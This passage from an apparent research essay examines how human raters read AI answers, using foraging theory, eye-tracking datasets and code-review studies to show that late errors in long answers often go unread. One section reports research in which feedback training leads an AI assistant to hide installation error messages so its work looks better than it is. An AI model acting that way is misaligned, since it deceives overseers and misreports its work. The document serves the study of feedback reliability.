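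The model can't explain why people abandon a text, since it discourages its simulated reader from doing so. After each sentence, the simulated reader can go on to the next one, return to an earlier one or stop, but it can't jump ahead to the next paragraph as a skimmer does.

A passage can also be coherent with the rest of the text without being valuable to the reader. The boiler answer's second discussion of the costs may fit perfectly, and so may its dangerous advice about the gas valve. Testing the threshold account would require a model that lets readers skip ahead and scores each passage by what it adds to their particular goal.

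### When visitors leave a web page

Visitors to a web page can leave whenever they like, unlike skimmers in a laboratory, who have a document to study. *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time* (Liu, White and Dumais, 2010) examines how long visitors stay. Liu and colleagues analysed 205,873 pages, each with at least 10,000 visits, using two weeks of data from people who had agreed to let a browser plug-in record their browsing.

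They borrowed their method from engineers who study when machines fail. The central quantity is the hazard, which is the rate at which visitors who are still on the page leave at a given moment. A falling hazard means that the longer people have stayed, the less likely they are to leave in the next second. The Weibull distribution, a standard formula for times to failure, gives the hazard after t seconds as

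h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k − 1),

and the share of visitors who are still there as

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The number λ sets the time scale, since about 63 per cent of visitors have left after λ seconds. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1, and falls if k is below 1.

Suppose λ is 60 seconds and k is 0.7. The formulas give these figures:

| Time on the page | Visitors still there | Chance of leaving in the next ten seconds |
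|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 75% | 16% |
| 60 seconds | 37% | 11% |
| 120 seconds | 20% | 9% |

If k were 1, the chance of leaving in the next ten seconds would be 15 per cent throughout.

Liu and colleagues found that k was below 1 for 98.5 per cent of pages and λ was 70 seconds or less for 80 per cent. They believe that visitors "screen-and-glean", first checking quickly whether a page is worth reading, then settling down to read it if it is.

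A falling hazard, meaning that visitors become less likely to leave the longer they stay, fits better with learning than with depletion alone. In the learning account, visitors arrive unsure whether the page is any good and find out within seconds. If every visitor simply used up the page at a similar rate and left when its yield fell to the average elsewhere, few would leave at first and the hazard would rise.

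The decline was steeper for pages about education, where the median k was 0.65, than for pages about vehicles, where it was 0.80. Each time a visitor's stay doubles, the hazard falls by about 22 per cent on the education pages and 13 per cent on the vehicle pages, using those medians. Liu and colleagues suggest that people screen less entertaining pages more harshly.

### Quick and slow visitors

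The hazard can also fall without anyone becoming less likely to leave. Suppose half the visitors to a page are quick and leave at a constant rate of 10 per cent a second, while the other half are slow and leave at a constant rate of 1 per cent a second. At first the overall rate is 5.5 per cent. After 30 seconds most of the quick visitors have gone, and the rate among those who remain is about 1.6 per cent. After a minute it is close to 1 per cent.

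This happens in any group of visitors who have different constant rates. The overall hazard h̄ is the average rate among those still on the page, and it changes according to

h̄′(t) = −(variance of the rates among visitors still there).

A variance is never negative, so the hazard keeps falling until everyone who remains has the same rate.

The close fit of the Weibull formula does not rule this out. Bernstein's theorem implies that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could also come from some mixture of people who each leave at a constant rate. Even with perfect records of how long people stayed, researchers could not tell the two explanations apart if the records combined all visitors to a page, as these did.

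The difference between pages about education and pages about vehicles is equally ambiguous. Visitors may screen education pages more harshly, or those pages may attract a wider range of visitors, such as students with an essay to write and people who clicked by mistake.

Even if every visitor gradually became more likely to leave as the page ran out of new information, the overall rate of leaving among those still on the page could fall, because quick visitors would leave early and slower ones would remain.

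The two explanations also overlap. A reader might leave quickly because they saw within two seconds that the page was about the wrong boiler, which is screening, or because they only wanted to copy a phone number and were going to leave quickly anyway. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by following the same people across many similar pages, or by changing the opening of a page at random and seeing who leaves. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing visits by how people arrived, for example from a search result or an advertisement. If the hazard fell much less within each group, the mixture would explain more of the pattern.

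Experiment 2 provides some independent support for screening. The skimmers glanced across each page before reading it, although they had only one article to read and could not leave for another site. Many web visitors probably do the same, but the browsing records can't show how much of the falling hazard this explains.

Liu and colleagues calculated the length of each visit from the time the next page opened, so they had to discard the last page of every session. Their results therefore leave out the visits after which people stopped browsing.

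### Leaving when an AI model has answered

A more recent experiment includes people who stopped. In October and November 2024, *The Washington Post* tested AI answers in its website's search function. Some readers saw only the usual list of articles. Others also saw an AI-written answer above the list, with links to up to five articles it cited. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers. The table shows what the readers did right after each search.

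| Next action | Usual results | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the usual results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in the answer | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

About 21 per cent of searches ended the session, both in the group shown AI answers and in the group that wasn't, although people might be expected to leave once they have an answer. The data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The AI answers led people who stayed to open fewer articles per search and made them about twice as likely to search again.

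People's reasons for leaving could still have changed, even though the totals were similar. With AI answers, more people may have left because they had what they wanted, and fewer because they had given up. Lee and colleagues note that not clicking can mean either that someone is satisfied or that they have lost interest.

Readers with AI answers made 29 per cent more searches than readers without them, and spent 74 seconds on search pages per search rather than 60. Foraging theory does not clearly predict how long readers will stay, because an AI answer puts more on the page, which is a reason to stay longer, but also makes the next search more rewarding, which is a reason to leave sooner.

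Both groups spent nearly the same time on the articles they opened, about 0.15 seconds per word, or 400 words a minute. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about 62 per cent of an article in that time. This figure is an average, so most people may have read a little over half, or some may have read everything while others left almost at once.

People spent 0.86 seconds per word of the answer on search pages with an AI answer, nearly six times as long as they spent per word on the articles. That time includes looking at the cited sources and the usual results, so it does not show that people read the answers more carefully than the articles. The records show which pages people opened and for how long, but not which words they read.

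## What a rater gains by reading further

Newspaper readers can stop when they have what they came for. A rater comparing two answers reads to reach a verdict, so the rater gains from another paragraph only if it might change that verdict, whereas a student gains from any new fact.

Suppose a rater is 80 per cent sure that answer A beats answer B and has one paragraph of B left to read. If that paragraph is equally likely to raise the rater's confidence to 95 per cent or lower it to 65, it is quite informative, but reading it won't change the verdict because the rater will choose A either way.

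Now suppose the paragraph takes 15 seconds to read and has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the rater's confidence in A to 30 per cent. In that case the rater should switch to B, which raises the chance of a correct verdict from 30 to 70 per cent. Reading the paragraph therefore raises expected accuracy by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The rest of the time, the rater becomes slightly more confident in A and the verdict stays the same.

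In general, if q is the rater's confidence in A after reading on, the value of reading is the average of

max(0, 1 − 2q).

Here 1 − 2q is the gain from switching to B, which is positive only when q is below one half.

Whether 0.02 is enough depends on what else the rater could do with 15 seconds. A fresh pair that lifts accuracy from 0.5, a pure guess, to 0.8 in 90 seconds yields an average of 0.05 per 15 seconds, so by Charnov's rule, with gains measured in correct verdicts, the rater should move on. The paragraph would be worth reading only if it took less than 6 seconds or had more than a 12.5 per cent chance of lowering confidence that far.

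By the same numbers, complete certainty would raise the rater's accuracy from 0.8 to 1, and new pairs yield the same gain in 60 seconds. A rater who is 80 per cent sure should therefore spend at most another minute on a pair, even if more time would remove all doubt. Looking up the claim about the gas valve could easily take longer.

### Looking further ahead

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, apply similar reasoning to people who read search results in order to make a decision. One example is a patent examiner looking for an earlier invention that would rule out a new patent. Their rule compares the cost of reading another document with

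(chance that the document contains relevant evidence) × (value of knowing the truth).

The value of one more document can exceed this product, which Fletcher and Stevenson treat as an upper limit. For the rater above, the product is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, half the correct figure. It is too low because the value of knowing the truth is an average over all cases, including those where the rater is already right, while evidence that changes the verdict tends to turn up when the rater is wrong and has more to gain.

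In simulated patent searches, the simplest version of the stopping rule, when it required strong evidence before acting, read 3.4 documents per application and reached the right decision 89 per cent of the time. A method designed to find a fixed share of the relevant patents read 2,148 documents and was always right. At the price the simulation put on each document, the extra reading cost far more than the better decisions were worth. Stopping early can therefore be sensible even when it leads to quite a few wrong decisions.

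As with a long preamble, looking only one paragraph ahead can make a rater stop too soon. Suppose the next paragraph takes 10 seconds to read and has a 30 per cent chance of lowering confidence in A from 80 per cent to 60. On its own it is worth nothing, because it can't change the verdict. But if confidence falls to 60, the paragraph after it, which also takes 10 seconds, has an even chance of lowering it to 30. Reading the first paragraph, and the second only if the first lowers confidence, is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. This takes 13 seconds on average. Fresh pairs would yield about 0.043 in that time, so the rater should read on.

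Fletcher and Stevenson found a similar effect when they simulated reviews of medical tests, where evidence builds up over many studies. Their rule generally did better when applied to documents in batches than one at a time.

### A model of when readers stop

While these calculations concern what a reader should do, López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire (2012), in *Continue or Stop Reading*, modelled what people actually do when choosing between two texts. They showed 22 people a topic, such as mountain tourism, and two French paragraphs of about 30 words each. Participants chose the paragraph more closely related to the topic, and a new paragraph then replaced the one they rejected. Each person made 120 of these choices while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

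The model uses two quantities. *Gap* is the difference between how closely the earlier paragraph relates to the topic and how closely the words read so far in the current one do. The researchers estimated this from how words are used in a large collection of French text. *Rank* is the number of fixations, or pauses of the eye, on the current paragraph. The simulated reader stops when

Gap > 1.768 − 0.090 × Rank.

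At the tenth fixation, the reader needs a gap of about 0.87 to stop. By the fifteenth, 0.42 is enough.

One of their examples shows why a reader should require a bigger gap early on. The topic was humanitarian organisations, and the earlier paragraph had a relatedness score of 0.62. The current paragraph began by discussing local authorities, and after a few words the gap was 0.44. The gap fell to 0.14 when the reader reached the word for refugees.

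López-Orozco and colleagues fitted the model to two thirds of their data and tested it on the rest. Its stopping points were off by 6.58 fixations on average, compared with 11.47 for the best random stopping rule. Gap ranges from 0 to 1, so the formula always puts the stopping point between the ninth and twentieth fixations. The model's success is modest because its average error is large for a range that narrow. The researchers also didn't compare it with a rule that stops after a fixed number of fixations, which might have done nearly as well.

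The model covers only cases where the earlier paragraph was closely related to the topic. When it was unrelated, people read the current paragraph much as they read the first paragraph of a trial. This suggests that a closely related earlier paragraph changes how people read the current one, although it doesn't show that they were weighing the value of further reading. *Decision-making in information seeking on texts*, which describes an experiment combining eye tracking with recordings of brain activity, notes that readers may stop when a text is either clearly related to the topic or clearly unrelated.

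Relatedness is also easier than accuracy to judge from a few words, so the results may not apply to raters looking for errors.

### From stopping to a pattern of inspection

When many raters stop early, far more of them inspect the early paragraphs of an answer than the late ones. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an answer has ten paragraphs and 10 per cent of the raters still reading stop after each one. Suppose also that a rater who reads a paragraph containing an error notices the error 60 per cent of the time. The chance that a rater catches an error in paragraph k is then 0.6 × 0.9^(k − 1).

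| Position of the error | Raters who reach it | Raters who read it but miss it | Raters who catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Paragraph 5 | 66% | 26% | 39% |
| Paragraph 10 | 39% | 15% | 23% |

Raters miss errors at the start of the answer only because they fail to notice them, but most raters who miss an error in the last paragraph stopped reading before they reached it. If raters noticed 90 per cent of the errors they read, the catch rate in paragraph 10 would rise only to 35 per cent.

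If the error is equally likely to be in any paragraph, a rater catches it 39 per cent of the time. But *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that in long AI-written summaries, statements the source doesn't support are concentrated towards the end. If each paragraph in the second half is three times as likely to contain the error as each paragraph in the first half, the catch rate falls to 34 per cent.

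The opening of an answer can also be more reliable than the rest. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of short biographies written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An automatic fact-checker judged about 97 per cent of the facts in the first sentence correct, compared with 92 per cent in the second and 91 per cent in everything after the first. Newer models may make fewer errors, but if the pattern persists, a rater who judges an answer by its opening will overrate it.

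The best experimental evidence on position comes from code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. They planted an unchecked condition in the first file and a missing command in the last, and swapped the two bugs for about half of the participants. 34 of 56 people found the unchecked condition when it was in the first file, and 18 of 50 found it in the last. For the missing command, 26 of 50 found it in the first file and 24 of 56 in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

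The rates for the unchecked condition, 61 and 36 per cent, are close to those for paragraphs 1 and 5 in the illustration, but the cause may be different. Participants had the first file on screen for nearly nine minutes on average and the last for about six, so many seem to have reached the last file but read it less thoroughly. Fregnan and colleagues also excluded people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so the experiment may understate how often people give up.

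The pattern is weaker in real projects. *Does Order Matter* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 proposed code changes, each affecting several files. Programmers later had to fix bugs involving 56.7 per cent of the files listed first and 61.5 per cent of those listed thirtieth. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, and such changes may be riskier for other reasons, so position may not explain the difference.

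### Whether finding an error is a reason to stop

How much longer a rater should read after finding an error depends on which answer contains it. If an error in B raises the rater's confidence in A from 80 to 95 per cent, resolving the remaining doubt is worth only 15 seconds of reading, given the yield of fresh pairs. If an error in A lowers that confidence to 55 per cent, it is worth up to 135 seconds. This may help explain why, as de Langis and colleagues found, raters often decide before finishing an answer and skip more of the one they reject.

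Someone trying to list every error needs to know instead whether errors cluster, as fish did in some of the ponds. In the biographies, Zhao and colleagues found only a weak tendency for one false fact to follow another, with a correlation of about 0.1. When they put a false statement in the first sentence and let the model continue, the accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point.

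Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, seem to have found the opposite. They collected 111 answers to questions about obscure facts in which the model made a mistake and then made further claims. In 92.5 per cent of these answers, at least one later claim was also wrong. When the researchers corrected the first mistake and had the model continue from there, the figure fell to 48.1 per cent. But replacing the mistake with a different false claim lowered the figure about as much, so the truth of the first claim does not seem to explain the drop.

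These results are compatible. The biographies contained about 60 facts after the first sentence. If each had a 9 per cent chance of being wrong, a second error would be almost certain even if errors were scattered at random. Zhao and colleagues' correlation compares each fact with the average for its own answer, so it can't show whether some answers are much worse than others. If some are, finding one error is a reason to expect more in the same answer.

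A rater who finds one error in a long answer should expect more errors, but has no reason to look for them if the answer would lose anyway.

A rater who finds a dangerous error in B can't be sure that A is better, because A may contain the same error. If there is a 20 per cent chance that A is equally dangerous, and in that case either answer is equally likely to be better, then choosing A without reading it would be right 90 per cent of the time. The remaining doubt justifies spending 30 seconds on A, which is long enough to look for the word "valve" but probably not to read the whole answer.

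So the rater can reasonably stop there, even though the winning answer will be dangerous in one case out of five. A rater who had to score each answer separately would have a reason to keep reading.

The code reviewers showed no sign of stopping after finding one bug. Of the 52 who found the unchecked condition, 26 also found the other bug, compared with 24 of the 54 who missed the unchecked condition. But their task was to comment on the whole change, so finding one bug didn't complete it.

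### What the developer wants from a verdict

Moving on quickly can also suit a developer who only wants as many correct verdicts as possible. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives a median wage of $15 an hour from a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. At that wage, reading the 15-second paragraph costs about 6 cents and adds 0.02 to expected accuracy. That is about $3.13 for each extra correct verdict, compared with $1.25 for fresh pairs.

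But developers usually want to know more than which answer is better. If both answers give the same dangerous advice, it doesn't affect the comparison, but a developer would still want to know about it. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI's contractors summarise what a user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. Under one of their guides, responses should offer "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear and natural style. A few paragraphs may be enough to judge the style, but not the accuracy. The critiques could at least give OpenAI some idea of which parts a contractor read.

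The calculations so far have also assumed that the rater cares about being right. With flat pay and no checks, a rater earns most by stopping as soon as they can give a plausible verdict. Raters may still read further out of conscientiousness or fear of losing the work.

Time limits can prevent even a conscientious rater from reading and checking everything. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a *Guardian* article about a rater of Google's Gemini models whose limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. The rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each in that time. Checking 60 facts at 15 seconds each would take all 15 minutes. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The respondents came from social media and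 worker networks, so they may not be typical.

Not all ratings are used for training. Google told *The Guardian* that its raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. A rating used only for measurement can still mislead a developer who takes it as a judgment of the whole answer.

### How unread text comes to count as approved

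A rater who reads only part of a text does a different kind of damage from a careless one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models raters whose effort is burdensome and hidden from the company that pays them. In the model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random.

Raters who stop reading early can reverse a measured preference, while raters who choose at random only make it look weaker. Suppose 80 per cent of people who read both answers in full would choose B, because the end of A is dangerous. If 70 per cent of raters choose at random and the rest read everything, B still gets 59 per cent of the verdicts. But if that 70 per cent stop halfway, and four fifths of them choose A for its good opening, A gets 62 per cent. Collecting more verdicts from the same mix of raters would only make the developer more certain of the wrong result.

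Partial readers are also harder to detect, because someone who always stops halfway may make consistent choices and agree with other raters who do the same. An unusual choice doesn't prove carelessness either, since people's preferences differ, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out.

Requiring raters to agree can make late errors even harder to catch. In the ten-paragraph illustration, suppose three raters read each answer independently and the developer acts only on errors that at least two of them report. The chance of acting on an error in paragraph 1 is 65 per cent, slightly higher than with one rater. For an error in paragraph 10, the chance falls from 23 per cent with one rater to 14 per cent with three.

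The underlying problem is that a lack of comments is ambiguous. Rahman and colleagues point out that a file may have no comments because it is correct, because someone checked it without commenting, or because nobody looked at it properly. A stored preference is ambiguous in the same way about every paragraph of the winning answer.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does with such judgments. In their model, people see only part of what an AI system has done and choose according to what they believe about the rest. Suppose a safe ending adds 1 to the value of an answer, a dangerous one subtracts 10, and a rater believes that 2 per cent of endings are dangerous. An unread ending then counts for

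0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78,

whether it is safe or dangerous. The reward model learns from the full text but receives the rater's estimate of the ending, so it learns to treat dangerous endings as nearly as good as safe ones.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on such feedback can lead an AI system to make its work look better than it is, or to sacrifice quality to make a good impression. In one example, an AI assistant learns to hide error messages while installing software, because people rate the installation more highly when they see no errors.

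The proof assumes that what people see depends only on what the system did. But what raters see of a written answer also depends on how far they choose to read. They stop in different places, so some will notice a dangerous ending and mark the answer down. In the illustration, raters notice an error in the last paragraph about two fifths as often as one in the first. Their ratings would therefore still give the reward model some evidence against dangerous endings, but much less than against dangerous openings.

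## Which parts of model answers raters read

The ten-paragraph illustration assumed that raters stop at a steady rate. Three research teams have recorded how people actually read answers while judging them.

De Langis and colleagues call their records PreferRead. Their 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. The pairs came from a public collection of conversations with an early AI assistant, and the researchers left out the longest tenth.

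Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, describe a dataset called IFLLM. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked AI models at least three questions on each, and rated the replies. About ten times a second, software logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

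In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker, which is more precise than a webcam, to record people who read a prompt, rated two answers one after the other, and then chose between them. The researchers call the answers LLM-generated but describe the collection they came from as human-generated, so people may have written some or all of them.

| | PreferRead | IFLLM | OASST-ETC |
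|---|---|---|---|
| People | 300 crowd workers | 59 crowd workers | 24 people with at least a master's degree |
| Answers on screen | Two, both blurred | One or two, in boxes that scroll | One at a time |
| What the software recorded | Words uncovered with the mouse | Estimated gaze and mouse position | Eye movements |
| Length of answers | 136 words on average, 338 at most | Whatever the models wrote | 58 words on average, to fit the screen |

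### Beginnings and endings

In PreferRead, people rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. This pattern is an average over many people, and different reading habits could produce it. If a fifth of raters stop halfway and the rest read everything, 20 per cent of the words in the second half go unread. The same share goes unread if every rater reaches the end but skips one word in five in the second half. Most raters who skip occasional words would still notice a safety warning in the last paragraph, but those who stop halfway would never see it.

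IFLLM suggests that people differ in how much of an answer they read. When Chang and colleagues grouped similar gaze records, they found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back over earlier text, and some barely read the answer at all. Individual records were irregular, with a lot of movement back and forth.

On average, the IFLLM workers also paid the most attention to the early part of an answer. They soon reached the end of short answers and then reread them, but stayed near the top of longer ones for more of the session. This may be because longer answers take more time to read, not because their length put workers off. At four words a second, someone can read 240 words in a minute, which is enough to finish a 200-word answer but only half of a 480-word one. The result does suggest that workers did not increase their reading time in proportion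 to the answer's length.

When answers were short, a large share of the recorded gaze fell near the end. Part of this could be measurement error. The rating questions were just below the answers, so if the webcam estimate was slightly too high, a rater reading a question would be recorded as looking at the last lines of the answer.

### Chosen and rejected answers

PreferRead participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. Workers in IFLLM were also more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it. Chang and colleagues found that a model using only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55 per cent of the time, while one that also used gaze and mouse movements did so 64 per cent of the time.

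When raters reject an answer they didn't finish, they may have stopped reading because they disliked it, but stopping early may also have led them to reject it. A rater who gives up on answer B after a rambling opening can't give it credit for good advice further down. Researchers could separate these two explanations by showing people randomly chosen amounts of each answer, but neither team did this.

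In 54 per cent of PreferRead trials, people went back to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38 per cent of trials and to the rejected one in 25 per cent. Among people who went back, 74 per cent returned to their chosen answer last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before deciding.

De Langis and colleagues call all of this re-reading, but they counted any return to a section that lasted at least a second. Someone who read half of A, looked at B and then came back to finish A would count as having re-read A, even if they saw every word only once. Long comparisons were also uncommon. People moved between sections 2.47 times on average, and reading the prompt and each answer once already takes two moves.

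OASST-ETC seems to show the opposite pattern, because participants spent more time per word on rejected answers, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "chosen" and "rejected" from the volunteers who had originally ranked the answers. Their own participants agreed with those labels only 58 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how people read answers that they themselves rejected.

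The wording of the answers may explain part of the difference. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran the same answers through a program that predicts eye movements in ordinary reading. The program had no information about anyone's preferences, but it also predicted longer reading times per word for the rejected answers, with a gap about 60 per cent as large.

The rejected answers were also shorter, which could raise the time per word. Suppose a rater reads at 0.25 seconds per word, then looks at the text for another five seconds while deciding on a rating. The average would be 0.38 seconds per word for a 40-word answer and 0.32 for a 75-word answer, even though the rater read both equally carefully.

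### What coverage can show

Average coverage of the answers in PreferRead was 55 per cent. A word counted as read only if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. People pass over words such as "a" and "the" more quickly than that, so raters may have read some of the other 45 per cent.

Other studies suggest that people skip many words even when they are reading properly. In OASST-ETC, participants' eyes never settled on 51 per cent of the words, even though most answers were only a few lines long. In Bai and colleagues' reading experiment, even the people with the most time skipped nearly a third of the words. In PreferRead, coverage of the prompts was 59 per cent, only slightly higher than coverage of the answers.

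People can also read a word without looking straight at it. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that readers of English and other left-to-right text attend to about 14 or 15 letters to the right of where their eyes rest, and three or four to the left. That is enough to take in the next word or two but not a paragraph, so a run of forty words that nobody looked at is much better evidence of skipping than forty scattered words that nobody looked at. The longest unread run, or the furthest point a reader reached, would therefore be a better measure of abandonment than coverage.

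The PreferRead figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. At 55 per cent coverage, a 130-word answer would contain about 58 words that did not count as read, yet people skipped an average of only 21.7 words in rejected answers. De Langis and colleagues don't define a skipped word. It may be one that the mouse never touched, in which case a word could count as unread without counting as skipped.

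Uncovering text with a mouse is also slower than normal reading. Participants averaged 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, or about 180 to 190 words a minute, compared with 225 words a minute for Duggan and Payne's students. Of the 20 people who mentioned the mouse tracking in a pilot survey, seven complained about it, mainly because it slowed them down.

The marginal value theorem predicts that slower reading will make people leave more of each text unread. In the earlier worked example, with ten seconds between texts, readers get 41 per cent of each text's value, but only 32 per cent if every text takes twice as long to read. Blurring also hides the headings and key words people normally use to decide where to look. For both reasons, PreferRead may exaggerate how much raters skip on an ordinary screen. But its participants judged only ten short pairs after being told to read carefully, and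 people who do this work all day may skip more.

The main problem with IFLLM is that Chang and colleagues removed some of the people who read least. They began with 83 workers and flagged 39 for looking at the answers too little. One threshold was that the furthest point a worker looked at had to average at least 30 per cent of the way through an answer. The researchers then checked the summaries workers had written of their conversations and removed 24 people, who had completed 9.4 per cent of the tasks.

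This makes sense for a dataset meant to train reward models, but IFLLM therefore can't show how common very light reading is. A developer who records only verdicts couldn't apply such a threshold. A low score could also come from a poor webcam, so some of the flagged workers may have been reading normally. The mouse records have a separate weakness, because the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, and people's mice probably follow their eyes less closely in everyday use.

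### From short answers to long ones

None of these datasets was built to study answers of several thousand words, and extrapolating from short answers can give almost any result. The table shows what could follow for a 3,000-word answer if the 22 words people skipped in a typical 130-word rejected answer were all at the end.

| Assumption | Words left unread out of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| People always skip the last 22 words | 22 |
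| People always skip the last sixth | 500 |
| People have the same small chance of stopping after every word | About 2,650 |

Under the last assumption, a reader has about a 0.3 per cent chance of stopping after any given word, so the average reader would get through about 350 words of the long answer.

The existing data could help choose between these assumptions. If people have a constant chance of stopping at each word, they should leave about 13 per cent of a 100-word answer unread and 33 per cent of a 300-word one. If they skip a fixed share, the two percentages should be the same. Neither assumption may describe a 3,000-word answer well, because it usually has headings that let a rater jump to a later section.

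Code review provides some evidence about longer material. Besides running their experiment with planted bugs, Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects. Files listed further down in a change received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether a file contained tests. The correlation between position and comments was weak, at about −0.2.

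Each item in a longer list is also less likely to receive a comment. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, a file with a 30 per cent chance of a comment in a five-file change would have about a 15 per cent chance in a fifteen-file change.

However, code reviewers do not always work from top to bottom. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Bouraffa and colleagues in which 44.6 per cent of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest changes. Raters might likewise begin a long report with the section that looks most important or most likely to be wrong. But code reviewers have more reason than raters to be thorough, since they may have to work with the code afterwards.

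Researchers may avoid long material because they expect more participants to give up. Fregnan and colleagues limited their experiment to five files of 44 to 63 lines each partly for this reason. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, only 106 completed every step and met the minimum standard of effort.

### Other explanations for unread endings

According to the foraging explanation, raters leave endings unread because the rest of the answer is unlikely to change their verdict and they could use the time better elsewhere. Fatigue, carelessness, page layout and repetitive endings could produce the same pattern.

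Steady fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because it would make people read the beginning of the second answer less carefully than the end of the first. In PreferRead, people rarely skipped the beginning of either answer, one of which they must have read second. Fregnan and colleagues discuss the related idea of attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence. If attention decrement restarts with each answer, it would look very much like a falling rate of gain.

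Raters could still skip more as they tire during a session. PreferRead presented each person's ten pairs in random order, so comparing early and late trials would show whether they did. But ten short pairs take less than 20 minutes to read at the recorded speed, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how raters read at the end of a working day.

Carelessness probably explains why some IFLLM workers barely read anything. It is a less convincing explanation for PreferRead, where raters skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose, because raters who were just careless would skip about as much of both.

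Coverage was almost the same for raters who agreed with each other (58 per cent) and those who disagreed (57 per cent). Those who disagreed spent slightly longer per word, which suggests that they disagreed more because the choices were difficult than because they rushed. De Langis and colleagues conclude from the similar coverage that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of judgments, but agreement is a poor test of quality because raters who read only part of an answer can still agree with one another.

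Layout has some effect on what people read. In IFLLM, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the left they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They also read the left-hand answer faster. PreferRead placed the two answers on random sides, so a preference for one side can't explain why people skipped more of the rejected answer. But every answer ended at the bottom of its box, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming last in the text from the effect of being lowest on the screen.

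Endings may also go unread because they contain less new information. Many answers finish with a summary or an offer of further help, and a rater who has seen dozens of these can guess what is coming. This fits foraging theory, in which a reader should leave when the yield drops, but the rater need not have reached a verdict. Repetition might also affect the measurements even if raters skip nothing. By the end of an answer about boilers, words such as "boiler" and "heating" are easy to predict. If raters read these words faster, more of the reading times will fall below the 160-millisecond limit.

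The code review experiment swapped the first and last files between two groups of participants, and both groups kept the first file on screen longer than the last. This separates the effect of position from that of content, and shows that in code, at least, people spend less time on later material even when it is no less informative. None of the three reading datasets includes a comparable experiment that reordered the paragraphs of an AI-written answer.

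A reader's goal also affects which parts of a text get attention. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) found that the extra attention people gave to the beginning of a passage depended on whether they had to answer a global or a local question about it. This effect, and the extra attention people gave to words relevant to the question, appeared mainly during rereading. The results only partly support information foraging theory, because people seem to adjust their rereading to what they need, but their first pass may depend more on habit.

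Asking raters why they stopped reading would probably not establish the reason. After Fregnan and colleagues showed participants the two bugs, about three quarters said that position had not affected whether they found them, even though it made a clear difference for one bug. Yet in an earlier survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64 per cent of 1,355 developers worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs. People may recognise the problem in general without noticing it in their own work.

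### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different response to some change in the task.

| Explanation | Change to the task | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive endings | Move the last paragraph earlier | People still skip that paragraph |
| Layout | Show each paragraph on its own screen, in the same place | People skip endings less |
| Fatigue | Show the same pair early or late in the session | People skip more when it comes late |
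| Foraging | Make the next pair take longer to reach | People read further before deciding |

Carelessness is harder to isolate. A bonus for correct verdicts should make careless raters read more, but it should also make foragers read more, because it raises the value of reading on.

Varying the wait before the next pair of answers is the most direct test of foraging, since the answers stay the same. None of the three reading studies did this. The nearest evidence comes from the fishing game, where players in the clustered versions stayed longer at each pond when the next one was further away.

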